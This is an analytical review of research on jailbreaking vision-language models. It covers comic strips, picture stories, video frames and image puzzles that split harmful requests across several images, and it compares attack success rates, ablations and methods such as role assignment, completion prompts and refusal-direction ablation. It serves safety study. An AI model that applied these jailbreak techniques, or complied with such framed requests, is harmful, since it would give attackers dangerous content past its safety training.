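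A guard model that receives the whole input can still misjudge it. The guard may be much smaller than the model it protects, and in the meme test the small open models were far worse than the commercial ones at working out the order of panels. It might therefore miss a story that the larger model can follow. Even a guard that read comics perfectly would sometimes be unsure what they were about. If it refused every comic with an 86% chance of being about a party, 14% of those refusals would be mistakes.

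Zhang and colleagues go further and propose that models prioritise completing a coherent story over scrutinising its panels. If so, a model could understand a comic and still fail to refuse. That failure would result from how developers trained the model and would not be an inevitable consequence of the comic format.

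## Experiments that spread a request across several images

In 2025 and 2026, several teams split harmful requests across a few images and counted how often models answered. Most also ran older image attacks on the same models, so readers can see how much the newer methods add.

### The first comic trial

Zhang and colleagues published the first trial that used comic sequences in October 2025. They used 1,556 harmful questions in eleven categories, 806 from MM-SafetyBench and 750 from the question set behind HADES. They turned each question into a comic and sent it, with a typed prompt about the story, to six commercial and five open models.

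They also tried the questions as plain text and with four older image attacks. One of these, FigStep-Pro, is the version of FigStep that splits the forbidden phrase over several images. These are the average success rates over the eleven models, in per cent:

| Method | MM-SafetyBench questions | HADES questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| Question written into an image | 12.0 | 9.4 |
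| HADES | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| FigStep | 34.5 | 27.2 |
| FigStep-Pro | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| Comic | 83.4 | 83.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall average of 83.5% for comics. Some of their other averages don't match their per-model results, which this table uses, but comics lead by at least 40 percentage points with either set of figures.

FigStep-Pro is the most useful comparison because it also uses several images. Spreading a request across images is evidently not enough to reach 83%. It seems to matter that the pieces are scenes rather than fragments of words, though the two methods also use different typed prompts, and the comic prompt gives the model a role to play. FigStep-Pro even did worse than ordinary FigStep on two of the open models, DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-1.6, perhaps because they had trouble reassembling the fragments.

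Zhang and colleagues' idea that models put the story ahead of scrutiny remains a hypothesis. The success rates are consistent with it, but they would be similar if the models never noticed that the story was harmful, or if comics conveyed the request better than a single picture does.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to take that last possibility seriously. Image generators tend to soften a harmful scene when asked to draw it directly, so a single picture may lose much of the request. A crowded picture can also lose detail when the model's encoder compresses it. Several simple pictures avoid both problems. Some of the comics' advantage over single-picture attacks may therefore come from conveying the request more completely, rather than from a special weakness for stories in the models.

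They also report that comics worked especially well in categories that describe procedures, such as illegal activity, fraud and privacy violation, where success rates typically exceeded 79%. They reason that an activity with steps is easy to turn into panels. This is plausible, but their detailed results for GPT-4o don't support it. Illegal activity had the lowest success rate of all eleven categories (72%), and fraud and privacy violation were at about 80%, just under the average of 81%. Hate speech, which has no obvious steps, reached 85%.

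### Other ways to divide a request

Two months later, in *VRSA*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a method much like the comic one. A language model chooses a setting that suits the request and breaks the request into four steps. An image generator draws the steps, and the researchers add captions and join everything into one image. They used 350 questions, 50 in each of seven categories, from SafeBench, the collection Gong and colleagues wrote for FigStep.

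VRSA's average success rate was 61% on GPT-4o, 63% on GPT-4.1, 52% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. FigStep's was 11% to 13% on the same four models. On four open models, VRSA succeeded 66% to 77% of the time. GPT-5-mini, as the judge, scored answers from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or higher counted as a success, whereas Zhang and colleagues required a 5.

VRSA does not always spread a request in the strict sense. In one published example, the caption under the first picture openly names the harmful subject, so checking each panel separately might catch the request.

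Some months before the comic trial, *MIRAGE* (You, Hooi and colleagues, March 2025) used picture stories as an attack, splitting each request into a setting, a character and an action. The researchers showed the model one picture of each over several turns, then asked it to play an assigned role and reconstruct what happened. They tested 2,000 requests from the RedTeam-2K collection and 320 from HarmBench on six models, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

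MIRAGE succeeded 43% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and test set, and averaged 50% on each set. Typed requests succeeded 2% to 12% of the time on the five models for which the paper gives results. MIRAGE beat the older attacks in every case except on Gemini 1.5 Pro with the HarmBench requests, where HADES succeeded 68% of the time and MIRAGE 66%.

These rates may be too low. You et al. first ran every answer through Perspective, a Google tool that detects toxic language, and people reviewed only the answers it flagged. Polite, well-organised harmful instructions contain little toxic language, so Perspective could easily have missed some.

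*PRISM* (Zou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) was inspired by return-oriented programming, a software attack in which an intruder chains together harmless snippets of a program's own code to make it do something its makers never intended. PRISM similarly splits a request into parts, draws them as small pictures within one image, and uses a typed prompt to lead the model through them. Unlike VRSA, it adjusts that prompt based on the target model's responses.

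On three open models, PRISM succeeded 91% to 92% of the time with SafeBench questions and 78% to 80% with MM-SafetyBench questions. The results for four commercial models varied much more:

| Model | SafeBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 43% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 95% | 87% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look equally vulnerable on one set of questions but very different on the other, so ranking models on a single set could be misleading.

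*MIDAS* (2026) also scatters the harmful parts of a request over several visual clues that the model has to combine. The paper argues that single-image methods add little extra reasoning and have limited success against well-defended commercial models. *TVChain* (2026) pairs a chain of pictures with a chain of text prompts, partly in response to earlier attacks that needed help from other models or worked poorly without access to the target's internals.

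### Pictures and words

All these attacks combine pictures with some text. VRSA's main results come from pictures with captions, but Zhao and colleagues also tested each part alone on GPT-4o, using the 50 questions about illegal activity. The attack succeeded 66% of the time with both, 52% with the pictures alone, and 12% with only the captions on a white background.

With so few questions, the difference between 66% and 52% is seven answers and could be due to chance, but the difference between 52% and 12% is twenty answers and is much harder to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues write that the picture-only version dropped steeply, but their figures show the reverse.

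On this model and topic, pictures were clearly more effective than words. This fits Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that refusal depends mostly on text, including text inside an image. GPT-4o may have recognised the request as harmful and refused it when the steps were written, but not when they were drawn.

By contrast, MIRAGE still worked fairly often when You and colleagues removed its pictures and told the story in words. Averaged over three open models and both test sets, the success rates were about 8% for plain typed requests, 36% for the story in words and 47% for the story in pictures. By that measure, most of the improvement came from the story, the assigned role and the rest of the conversation, and the pictures added the remaining 11 percentage points.

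The two trials also had different results when words were added to the pictures. Captions seemed to help VRSA, while written descriptions lowered MIRAGE's success rate by 7 to 14 points. One possible reason is that VRSA's captions are part of the image, while MIRAGE's descriptions accompany the images as text, where a model's safety training usually works better. The trials also used different models, GPT-4o for VRSA and three older open models for MIRAGE.

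Zou and colleagues removed the image and the text from PRISM one at a time. Success rates fell from 59–95%, depending on the model, to 8–32%. They correctly conclude that the attack needs both, but this is not very surprising, because PRISM's typed prompt mostly refers to parts of the image and doesn't specify the request by itself, while the image alone contains no task. Testing whether pictures matter in themselves would require putting the same content into words, as You and colleagues did.

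### How many pictures, and in how many turns

If spreading a request across pictures makes it harder to recognise, using more pictures should help, at least up to a point. You et al. tested this on Gemini 1.5 Pro by dividing the same content among one to five pictures. The success rate was 12.3% with one picture, 65.6% with three, and 67.0% with either four or five. PRISM's success rate also rose from one to four pictures and barely changed with a fifth or sixth.

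The results for VRSA were slightly different. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o with one to six pictures, the success rate rose and then fell as they added more. They attribute the fall to longer sequences making it harder for the model to work out what the attacker wants. The comic-reading tests in the previous section give this some support, because even strong models did much worse at ordering strips of seven or more panels.

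However, the dip could have simpler explanations. VRSA puts all its panels into a single image, so each panel may get less space as the number grows. The test also used only 50 questions, so a modest dip is hard to distinguish from noise. PRISM also packs its pictures into one image, and its success rate levelled off instead of falling.

The jump in success rate from one picture to three in MIRAGE is much too large to be noise. It is some of the best evidence that division itself matters, but Zhang and colleagues' remarks about image generators point to a weakness. Although You and colleagues meant to keep the content constant, a generator that has to fit a setting, a character and an action into one picture may leave something out. If so, the single-picture version failed partly because it contained less of the request.

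In another test, Zhao and colleagues started with a simple version of VRSA, then improved how well the setting fit the request, how smoothly the steps connected, and how closely each picture matched its step. Success on GPT-4o rose from 48% to 66%, or nine more questions out of 50. This suggests that an attack works better when the model can follow the story easily. A model that fails to answer a muddled comic may therefore be failing to understand it rather than resisting the attack, and it could become more vulnerable as it gets better at reading pictures.

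It is less clear whether sending the images one at a time works better than sending them together. Sending everything in a single turn reduced MIRAGE's success rate by 11 to 17 points on the three open models. You and colleagues had expected this, because earlier work on text suggested that a gradual conversation makes models less vigilant. But Zhao and colleagues found that both arrangements succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o. Older open models may be worse at handling several images at once, in which case the advantage of separate turns has little to do with vigilance.

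### Video frames

The same approach extends to video, since a model receives a video as a series of still frames. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, Wang, He and colleagues tested four-frame videos. They used 2,000 requests on three small open models, and a sample of 160 on GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each frame of their videos shows the harmful request as a typed heading, worded slightly differently from the frame before, and the videos contain no story. The method is therefore a typographic attack in video form rather than a request spread across several images.

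The results still give some evidence about the effect of using several images. The average success rate over the five models was 25.9% for a single FigStep image, 28.6% for a video that repeated that image four times, and 36.4% for the video with varied wording. The single image and the video that repeats it contain the same information, so the difference between their success rates can't come from a better-told request.

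However, that difference is small and doesn't extend to other kinds of image. Wang and colleagues repeated six types of image in this way, including an ordinary picture and one with altered pixels. The average success rate went up for three types and down for the other three. Apart from FigStep, no type changed by more than 1.3 points. Their general claim that repetition makes an image attack stronger therefore rests mostly on the FigStep result.

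The advantage of varied wording also depends on the judge. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the varied video beat the repeated image by 10.0 points on Qwen2-VL and 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-VL. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, more answers were labelled harmful for every method, and the lead shrank to 3.7 and 1.9 points. The order of the methods stayed the same, but a two-point lead is weak evidence for treating video as a separate danger.

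The video results are also relevant to the claim that procedures make the best comics. On Qwen2-VL, the varied video succeeded on 91% of requests about malware, 83% about illegal activity and 80% about fraud, but only 19% about hate speech. A single FigStep image showed a similar pattern, with 63%, 56%, 56% and 10% in the same order. So procedural requests did well even when nobody had divided them into steps. Both methods give the model a numbered list to fill in, which suits a request for instructions much better than a request for insults.

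VRSA divides requests into steps, but on GPT-4o it was not clearly more successful with requests for procedures than with other requests. It succeeded on 56% of questions about fraud and malware and 60% of those about hate speech. With 50 questions per category, this difference is too small to rank the categories.

### Comparing the trials

The five main trials use different questions, models and judges, so their headline figures can't be ranked directly. All of them did test FigStep, which gives a rough common reference. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across models and question sets:

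| Attack | Test requests | Models | Success rate | FigStep in the same trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 2,000 and 320 | 6 | 43–66% | 12–31% |
| PRISM | SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench | 7 | 43–95% | 30–89% |
| Comics | 1,556 | 11 | 23–100% | 2–87% |
| VRSA | 350 | 8 | 52–77% | 11–68% |
| Video | 2,000, or 160 on commercial models | 5 | 30–44% | 14–35% |

In each trial, the newer method beat FigStep on every model across all topics combined. This is fairly strong evidence that several pictures with a guiding prompt can get past refusals that a single image of text can't. It is weaker evidence about the size of the advantage, because each team had an incentive to make its own method work well and probably took less care with the older attacks.

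FigStep's success rate varies widely with the test conditions. On GPT-4o, it was 48% when Gong and colleagues tested it, 33% and 35% on the two question sets that Zou and colleagues used, 12% and 7% on the two that Zhang and colleagues used, and 11% when Zhao and colleagues tested it. All four groups nominally tested the same attack on the same model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, which may account for some of the spread, and differences in the questions and scoring rules probably account for much of the rest.

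The choice of questions can greatly affect measured success rates. Three of SafeBench's ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, which many people would not consider harmful. In PRISM's tests on open models, every method succeeded at least 84% of the time on these topics. Including them raises every method's average and makes the methods look more alike. Zhao and colleagues left them out. Wang and colleagues included health advice, but their varied video succeeded on only 8% of those requests on Qwen2-VL, presumably because Llama Guard rarely classifies health answers as unsafe.

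Zhao and colleagues also ran PRISM as one of their comparisons, which makes their trial close to a replication. Both teams tested the same version of LLaVA-1.6, and their trials had seven topics in common. On those topics, PRISM succeeded 89% of the time in the original trial and FigStep 61%. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, PRISM succeeded 71% of the time and FigStep 68%, so PRISM's lead shrank from nearly 30 points to three.

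The original result could still be correct. Zhao and colleagues did not let any method query the target model in advance, so PRISM could not adjust its prompt, and they warn that their results may differ from published ones for this reason. They also used a different judge. On GPT-4o, PRISM still scored 41% in their tests, far higher than FigStep. But much of PRISM's success on LLaVA may have come from tuning the prompt rather than from dividing the request.

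Seven of the nine people who ran the comic trial had also worked on PRISM, and the two methods have much in common, so the two trials are not fully independent. MIRAGE, VRSA and the video study come from other teams, so the basic finding doesn't depend on a single group. The 83.5% average for comics is the highest of the broad averages, but no other team in the table tried to reproduce it.

The rates also describe older models. The newest in the table, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, came out in the autumn of 2025, and MIRAGE's targets are from 2023 and 2024. Developers have released several generations since.

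Tan and colleagues, whose story-frame comics are the closest follow-up to this work, make the more basic criticism that the earlier picture-story attacks aimed mainly at a high success rate. The earlier researchers used fairly long stories, tested mostly harmful goals and relied on an automated judge to decide what counted as harmful. As a result, it was unclear how short a story could be and still work, or whether a model that resisted such stories would also refuse harmless ones. Tan and colleagues made both harmful and harmless versions of their short comics to find out.

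## Experiments that separate the pictures from the story

A comic jailbreak differs from a typed request in at least four ways: it uses pictures, tells a story, usually gives the model a role to play, and asks the model to complete something instead of answering a question. Developers can't tell from a high overall success rate which of these is responsible. They need to know because extra safety training on pictures won't help much if the same story works just as well in plain text.

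The best evidence comes from experiments that change one ingredient and keep the others fixed. Few studies have managed this cleanly.

### The design of ComicJailbreak

Tan and colleagues published ComicJailbreak, a collection of comics, in March 2026. The revised version covers 20 models, six commercial and 14 open. The collection starts from 300 short goals in ten areas, including fraud, malware, harassment and disinformation. Of these, 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on the same sensitive topics come from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The other 100, all harmful, come from a second set, JailbreakV.

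The researchers used GPT-5 to write short comic scripts for five kinds of output: an article, computer code, an instructional guide, a social media post and a public speech. Each script ends with a blank surface in the third panel, such as a sheet of paper or a phone screen. Language models shortened each goal into a title or instruction that would fit there, and people checked that the wording kept the original meaning. Not every goal suits every kind of output, so the 300 goals produced 1,167 comics, harmful and harmless combined. In a typed prompt accompanying each comic, the researchers asked the model to act as a comic writer and fill in what comes next.

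Harmful and harmless goals go into the same templates, so only the words in the third panel differ. If a model refuses the harmful version and answers the harmless one, it is reacting to those words. If it refuses both, it is probably reacting to the topic or the format.

ComicJailbreak puts the whole goal in the third panel of its comics, so it tests whether a story around a visible request weakens refusal, not whether a model can be led to a request that no panel contains.

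Tan and colleagues appear to calculate each template's success rate as a share of all 200 harmful goals, including goals that the template doesn't fit. This hardly affects the article template, which fits every goal, but only 87 goals have a code comic. Even if every code comic had worked, the code template could not have scored above 43.5%, so its low rates are poor evidence that models resist requests for harmful code.

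Tan and colleagues compared the comics with three controls. The first was the goal as typed text, and the second was a known text-only jailbreak that gives the model a role and rules against refusing. For the third, they wrote the goal across three unrelated meme pictures and asked the model to respond to the text in the image.

The memes barely worked. Their highest success rate on any model was 22.5%, and on 16 of the 20 models even the best meme did worse than plain text. On every model, at least one of the five comic templates beat all three memes. Readable words in a picture are evidently not enough to jailbreak these models.

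However, the missing story is not the only difference between the memes and the comics. The memes contain the goal in its original wording, while the comics use a shorter and sometimes milder title. For example, a goal about encouraging a person to gamble away their savings became the title of a speech about the benefits of doing so. The meme prompt also gives the model no role to play and nothing to complete.

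### The same story in words

For a closer test, Tan and colleagues told the same stories in text. They used three smaller open models and compared the reworded goal with no story, the story in words, and the comic. They also removed the first or second panel from the comic. These are the ensemble success rates, in per cent:

| Model | No story | Text story | Comic | Comic without first panel | Comic without second panel |
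|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43 | 96 | 89 | 93.5 | 95 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39 | 65.5 | 86 | 88.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90 | 90 | 91.5 |

On Gemma and Qwen, the text story accounts for essentially the whole effect. Out of 200 goals, the text and comic results differed by only five on Qwen, and the comic succeeded on 14 fewer than the text on Gemma. On Llama, however, the text story produced a little over half of the increase, and the pictures added another 41 goals.

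The ensemble rates on Gemma and Qwen are close to their ceiling, which can hide differences between single versions. On Qwen, comics succeeded more often than text for social media posts (51% against 26.5%) and speeches (42% against 17.5%), but less often for instructional guides (67% against 76.5%). On Llama, the advantage for comics also came mainly from posts (68% against 20%) and speeches (51% against 29.5%), while articles did better as text. On Gemma, text matched or beat the comic for every kind of output except articles. Pictures can therefore raise success rates a lot, but only for some models and some kinds of writing, and nobody has explained the pattern.

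A second measure is the share of harmless goals for which a model refused at least one version. This share was higher for all three models when the story was in words than when it was a comic: 8% against 0% on Gemma, 29% against 13% on Llama, and 15% against 6% on Qwen. The comics seem to make these models less inclined to refuse, whether or not the request is harmful. Tan and colleagues write that comics consistently produced the fewest refusals, but Llama refused fewer harmless goals with no story (8%) than with a comic (13%).

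Gemma also often added a disclaimer when it answered the text stories. Some answers began with a warning about the content and then provided it anyway. In those cases the model had apparently detected the problem, so the story can't have worked by concealing it.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the story drives much of the effect and that pictures strengthen it on some models. The claim about pictures is better supported, because the text version and the comic tell the same story. The claim about the story is less certain because, in the condition with no story, the model apparently received only the reworded goal, without the role or the invitation to fill in the rest. The jump from 14.5% to 87.5% on Qwen could therefore come from the story, the role or the invitation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests that separate them.

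Part of the "no story" rate also comes from rewording and repeated attempts, not from how the request looks. Each goal had up to five reworded versions, which gave it more chances to succeed. On Gemma, the original typed goal succeeded 19.5% of the time, a single version reworded as an article title 31.5%, and all the versions together 43%.

### How much of a sequence a story frame needs

The last two columns of the table are the strongest evidence against the idea that a sequence of images causes the failure. Removing one of the three panels never lowered the ensemble rate by more than 2.5 points, and the rate rose in four of the six cases, so the models don't need a developing plot to answer.

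Results for single templates were less stable. Without the second panel, the success rate of instructional guides on Llama fell from 35.5% to 15%, and Llama refused 31% of the harmless guides instead of 7%. Without the first panel, the success rate of social media posts on Qwen fell from 51% to 30.5%. Removing one panel can therefore affect the results on a given model, although the other templates usually made up for the loss.

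Tan and colleagues infer that the stated goal and the invitation to complete the comic account for most of the jailbreak's effect. This is consistent with one reasoning record from a Qwen model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The record contains statements that the request is harmful and that the task is to complete a comic, followed by a plan to write the text but present it as a joke. But Tan and colleagues looked at a small, hand-picked set of these records and offer them only as illustrations. They also never removed both of the first two panels, so they didn't test whether a single picture with the same typed prompt would be enough.

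None of this settles the matter for spread requests. Removing either of the first two panels from a story frame leaves the request intact, but every panel in a spread request is supposed to carry part of the request, so removing one also removes content. If the success rate then dropped, the cause could be either the weaker story or the missing content. The text version has a similar problem. Converting a story frame to text only moves one short sentence from a picture to the prompt, while converting a spread request means describing scenes whose meaning may have been unclear in the drawing. The writer has to decide what each scene shows, and the description may state the harmful part more openly than the picture did.

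### A story with a missing middle

In *The Plot Twist*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that falls between the two types. It shows the model one scene from before a harmful event and one from after it, but not the event itself, much as Cohn's strip never shows the owl eating the mouse. The model must then choose the question that best fits the story from a list and answer it. The list includes the original harmful question in plain words, so the pictures add context to a request that still appears in the text.

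Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on Janus-Pro, an open model that can both read and draw pictures, with 520 requests from one collection and 400 from another. Everything went into a single prompt. The success rates were:

| Version | AdvBench (520 requests) | HarmBench (400 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes described in words | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| Scenes as pictures | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| Both | 85.0% | 75.3% |

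Stories told in words and stories told in pictures jailbroke the model equally often. Combining the two raised the success rate on only one of the two collections. When the model drew the scenes itself over several turns, the success rates rose to 94.6% and 91.3%, so the form of the conversation mattered at least as much as the form of the story.

The missing event also seems to have mattered little. With the HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 88.3% of the time using only the scene from before the event, 89.3% using only the scene from after it, and 91.3% using both. The attack starts with a list that contains only the harmful question and adds harmless ones if the model gives a safe answer. On Janus-Pro, the single-question list was already enough, so the model didn't have to infer anything from the pictures to choose the question.

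These rates come from Llama Guard 4, which classified answers as safe or unsafe but didn't check whether they were relevant. When Guo and colleagues counted only answers that were both unsafe and relevant, the rates for the full attack fell from 94.6% to 72.6% and from 91.3% to 41.5%. They didn't repeat the comparison of words and pictures under this stricter rule, so one version might still have produced more useful answers than the other.

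### What raised the success rate of the first comics

Zhang and colleagues, whose comics do spread the request, tested their method in stages on six categories of questions from MM-SafetyBench:

| What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The question turned directly into one image | 13.1% |
| Comic panels joined in one image, simple prompt | 58.6% |
| Comic panels as separate images, simple prompt | 59.8% |
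| Separate panels with added instructions and a role | 78.7% |

They take this as evidence that presenting a story in sequence greatly increases success, even with a simple prompt. The large increase came from replacing a direct image with a comic. Sending the panels together or separately changed success by 1.2 points, less than the 3.1-point difference between two figures they report for what looks like the same setting (59.8% and 62.9%).

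The increase from 13% to 59% has several possible causes besides the story. Before the comic is drawn, a language model expands each question with the resources and steps the activity involves, so the comic contains information that the original question doesn't. The panels also include dialogue or narration, and the first panel gives the objective. The image generator may also have lost much of the request when it drew the direct image, so the 13% could mean that models refuse single pictures or that they often can't make out the request.

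Zhang and colleagues didn't give the model the expanded script as plain text, which would have been a fair test of whether the pictures mattered. If the text also succeeded 59% of the time, the added detail and the prompt would fully explain the attack's success, but if the model refused nearly all of it, the pictures would be responsible.

The closest substitutes are Zhao and colleagues' comparison with VRSA and You and colleagues' with MIRAGE, where pictures outperformed words by 40 and 11 points, respectively. The VRSA comparison is inexact because the captions don't fully retell the pictures. Still, both results differ from the story-frame results on Gemma and Qwen, where pictures added almost nothing to the ensemble rate. It makes sense that pictures would matter more when they have to convey the request than when they only accompany it.

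The rest of the increase in Zhang and colleagues' test came from typed text. One added prompt asks the model to fill in a list and forbids it to apologise. Replacing the simple prompt with this one gave a success rate of 70.1%, and using both gave 73.2%. Adding an investigator role raised it to 78.7%. Because the list prompt also forbids apologies, the test can't separate the effect of inviting the model to complete something from the effect of banning refusals.

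The figures may also cover different sets of questions. Four of them (59.8%, 62.9%, 70.1% and 73.2%) match whole numbers of questions out of 97, the size of the illegal-activity category, so they may come from that category alone. The 78.7% looks like an average over all six categories. If so, part of the apparent benefit of the role may come from easier questions, because the full attack did worst on illegal activity when tested on GPT-4o.

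The investigator's role openly treats the comic as the record of a crime, so a model that complies has been told that the activity is criminal. At that stage, the attack gives the model an acceptable-sounding reason to describe the harm and no longer depends on the model overlooking it.

### Role-play and completion without a story

Attacks that use a role or an invitation to complete something can work very well without a story. In Tan and colleagues' trial, the text-only jailbreak with a role and rules against refusing succeeded on 94% of harmful goals with Gemma, 91% with Llama and 69% with Qwen2.5-VL. These rates count one attempt per goal, while the comic rates in the table above allow up to five versions. On these older open models, someone who wanted harmful text would have gained little by drawing a comic.

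That jailbreak failed on some newer models where comics still worked. On Qwen3.5 9B, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, while comics succeeded 86% of the time. Developers have probably trained their models against well-known wording like this, and the training doesn't seem to extend to an invitation to finish a comic. The difference in success rates also means that the comics aren't just the old text jailbreak in another form, even though both assign a role.

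Gong and colleagues' test of FigStep is still the clearest evidence that asking a model to complete something makes a jailbreak more effective. Success rates collapsed when they asked a plain question instead. But the test also changed what the image contained, and none of the comic studies has compared a completion request with a direct question about the same comic. For now, the importance of completion in comics is a reasonable guess based on a different attack.

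### Matched text and pictures

Azulay and colleagues built text and picture versions of the same attacks, though not as comics, and ran them on much newer models. They removed the harmful words from 159 harmful requests in HarmBench, and the model had to recover those words from a puzzle.

In the cipher, each word of the request becomes a symbol, and the model gets a key. The picture version uses drawn symbols and the text version uses nonsense words. In the object swap, a harmless object takes the place of a harmful one in a scene, and in the word swap, a placeholder takes the place of a harmful word on something like a book cover. Both have the same text version, in which a harmless word replaces the harmful one in ordinary sentences. The riddles ask the model to work out each missing word from an analogy. These are the success rates within five tries, in per cent, with text first and pictures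 second:

| Model | Cipher | Object swap | Word swap | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 → 40.9 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 8.1 → 12.9 | 39.6 → 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 32.8 | 67.9 → 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 → 14.5 | 19.0 → 45.6 | 19.0 → 48.6 | no comparison |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 16.9 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 24.5 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 → 86.2 | 29.5 → 35.6 | 29.5 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 |
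| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 → 87.4 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 39.0 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 38.4 |

Pictures did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and text in 12, and six of the differences are smaller than three points. Azulay and colleagues emphasise the cases where pictures did better, especially the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, and describe a general gap between safety with text and with pictures. Their table supports the narrower claim that some models are much weaker against some picture attacks than against the text equivalents, and that the reverse is about as common.

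A success rate can fall for two very different reasons, though. The model may refuse more, or it may fail to solve the puzzle. Azulay and colleagues had their judges record refusals and misunderstandings separately. These are the results for all attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Fully complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
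| Picture cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Text riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| Picture riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

Claude refused both attacks less often when they used pictures, even though one attack became more successful and the other less. The picture riddles failed mostly because the model got them wrong. Azulay and colleagues conclude that such attacks could become more effective as models get better at reading pictures.

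Pictures don't seem to weaken refusal every time the model understands them. If we leave out the misunderstandings, Claude refused 96% of the text ciphers and 73% of the picture ciphers, but 60% of the text riddles and 80% of the picture riddles. This suggests that the lower uncorrected refusal rate for picture riddles came from confusion, while the one for picture ciphers was at least partly a real weakness. The correction is rough, because a model can refuse a suspicious puzzle without solving it.

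Similarly, if a comic elicits harmful answers less often than its text version, the model may have failed to follow the story. A judge that only labels answers as harmful or harmless would not detect this.

The evidence that the format matters is more consistent for words inside images. FigStep is one example. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) describes another attack that consists of text in images, compares it with a text-only version, and attributes its success to getting around defences designed for text. ComicJailbreak's memes are a counterexample, since most of the 20 models resisted words in an image at least as well as typed ones when the prompt simply asked for a response.

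### More pictures or more relevant pictures

If comics work because they contain many pictures, adding pictures to other attacks should also help. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* tested this with an existing attack that arranges twelve tiles in one image. Three tiles contain parts of the request as text, and the other nine are distractions. On GPT-4o, adding an unrelated harmless picture did not help. The 313 harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time as typed text, 0% with the unrelated picture, and 28.4% with the attack image.

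They then filled the nine distracting tiles with one, three or nine different pictures and changed nothing else. The variety of pictures had no detectable effect on the success rate. On Gemma 3 4B, the rate was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

Earlier versions of this experiment seemed to show a large effect, with the success rate on Gemma rising by 46 points as the number of tiles grew from one to twelve. The researchers later realised that the text of the request was missing from the smaller image and visible in the largest one, so they had been measuring whether the model could see the request. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing comics with different numbers of panels. MIRAGE's jump between one picture and three, for example, needs this check.

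The content of the pictures did matter for one model. When the researchers replaced scenes related to the request with scenes drawn for other requests, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 12 points. The other four models in the main comparison showed no significant change. The replacement scenes also came from harmful requests, so the drop may have happened because they made Qwen more cautious, not because the related scenes had made it less cautious.

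Small formatting choices can matter even more. Two versions of the attack image that differed in their white padding and borders had success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma, with one attempt per request. That 19-point gap is larger than many of the differences between attacks in this field. Researchers comparing a comic with a single picture therefore have to account for layout, lettering size and empty space before they can attribute a difference in success rate to the story.

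### The missing test with shuffled panels

Shuffling the panels is the most direct way to test whether their sequence matters. The shuffled panels contain the same objects, words and total amount of information, so a drop in the attack's success rate would suggest that the story's order contributes to it. Brain researchers used scrambled comics for this purpose more than a decade ago. None of the comic or picture-story attack studies reports such a test, including those by Zhang, Tan, Zhao, You and Guo and their colleagues.

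Li and colleagues' work on Chinese memes comes closest, but it tested comprehension rather than refusal. When given shuffled panels, open models often gave a plausible left-to-right order that ignored cause and effect or the flow of a conversation.

The results of a shuffled attack would also need careful interpretation. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which randomly shuffling harmful images and text made it easier to get past a model's safety training. A scrambled comic might therefore succeed because shuffling interferes with the model's refusal, even though it makes the story harder to follow. And if the procedure is familiar, a capable model could reorder the steps from general knowledge, in which case the success rate would hardly change whether or not the story helps the attack.

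Researchers could deal with both problems by asking a harmless question about each shuffled comic, to check that the model still understands it, and by including requests whose meaning depends on the order, like Maya's two panels about the surprise party. Shuffling should barely reduce the success of a story frame, because the whole request is in one panel. If shuffling made a request spread across several panels much less successful while the model could still describe every panel, that would be the first good evidence that the sequence itself contributes to the jailbreak.

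## What measurements inside models show

The experiments so far varied a model's inputs and measured its outputs, so they can't show whether a model that answers a harmful comic failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can investigate this more directly in open models, because they can record the numbers a model computes at every step. None of the studies below measured a model while it processed a comic, so their relevance depends on how closely their inputs resemble one.

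### The refusal direction and the logit lens

A language model processes its tokens in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector, which represents the token and its context. The vector at the last token of the prompt matters most for refusal, because the model generates the first word of its answer from it.

The refusal direction is a pattern in these vectors that accompanies refusal. To find it, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through a model, average the vectors h for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

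r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests).

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this single direction, r, from a text model's activity largely stopped the model from refusing, while adding r made it refuse harmless requests. Researchers measure how closely the model's vector for a new prompt points along r.

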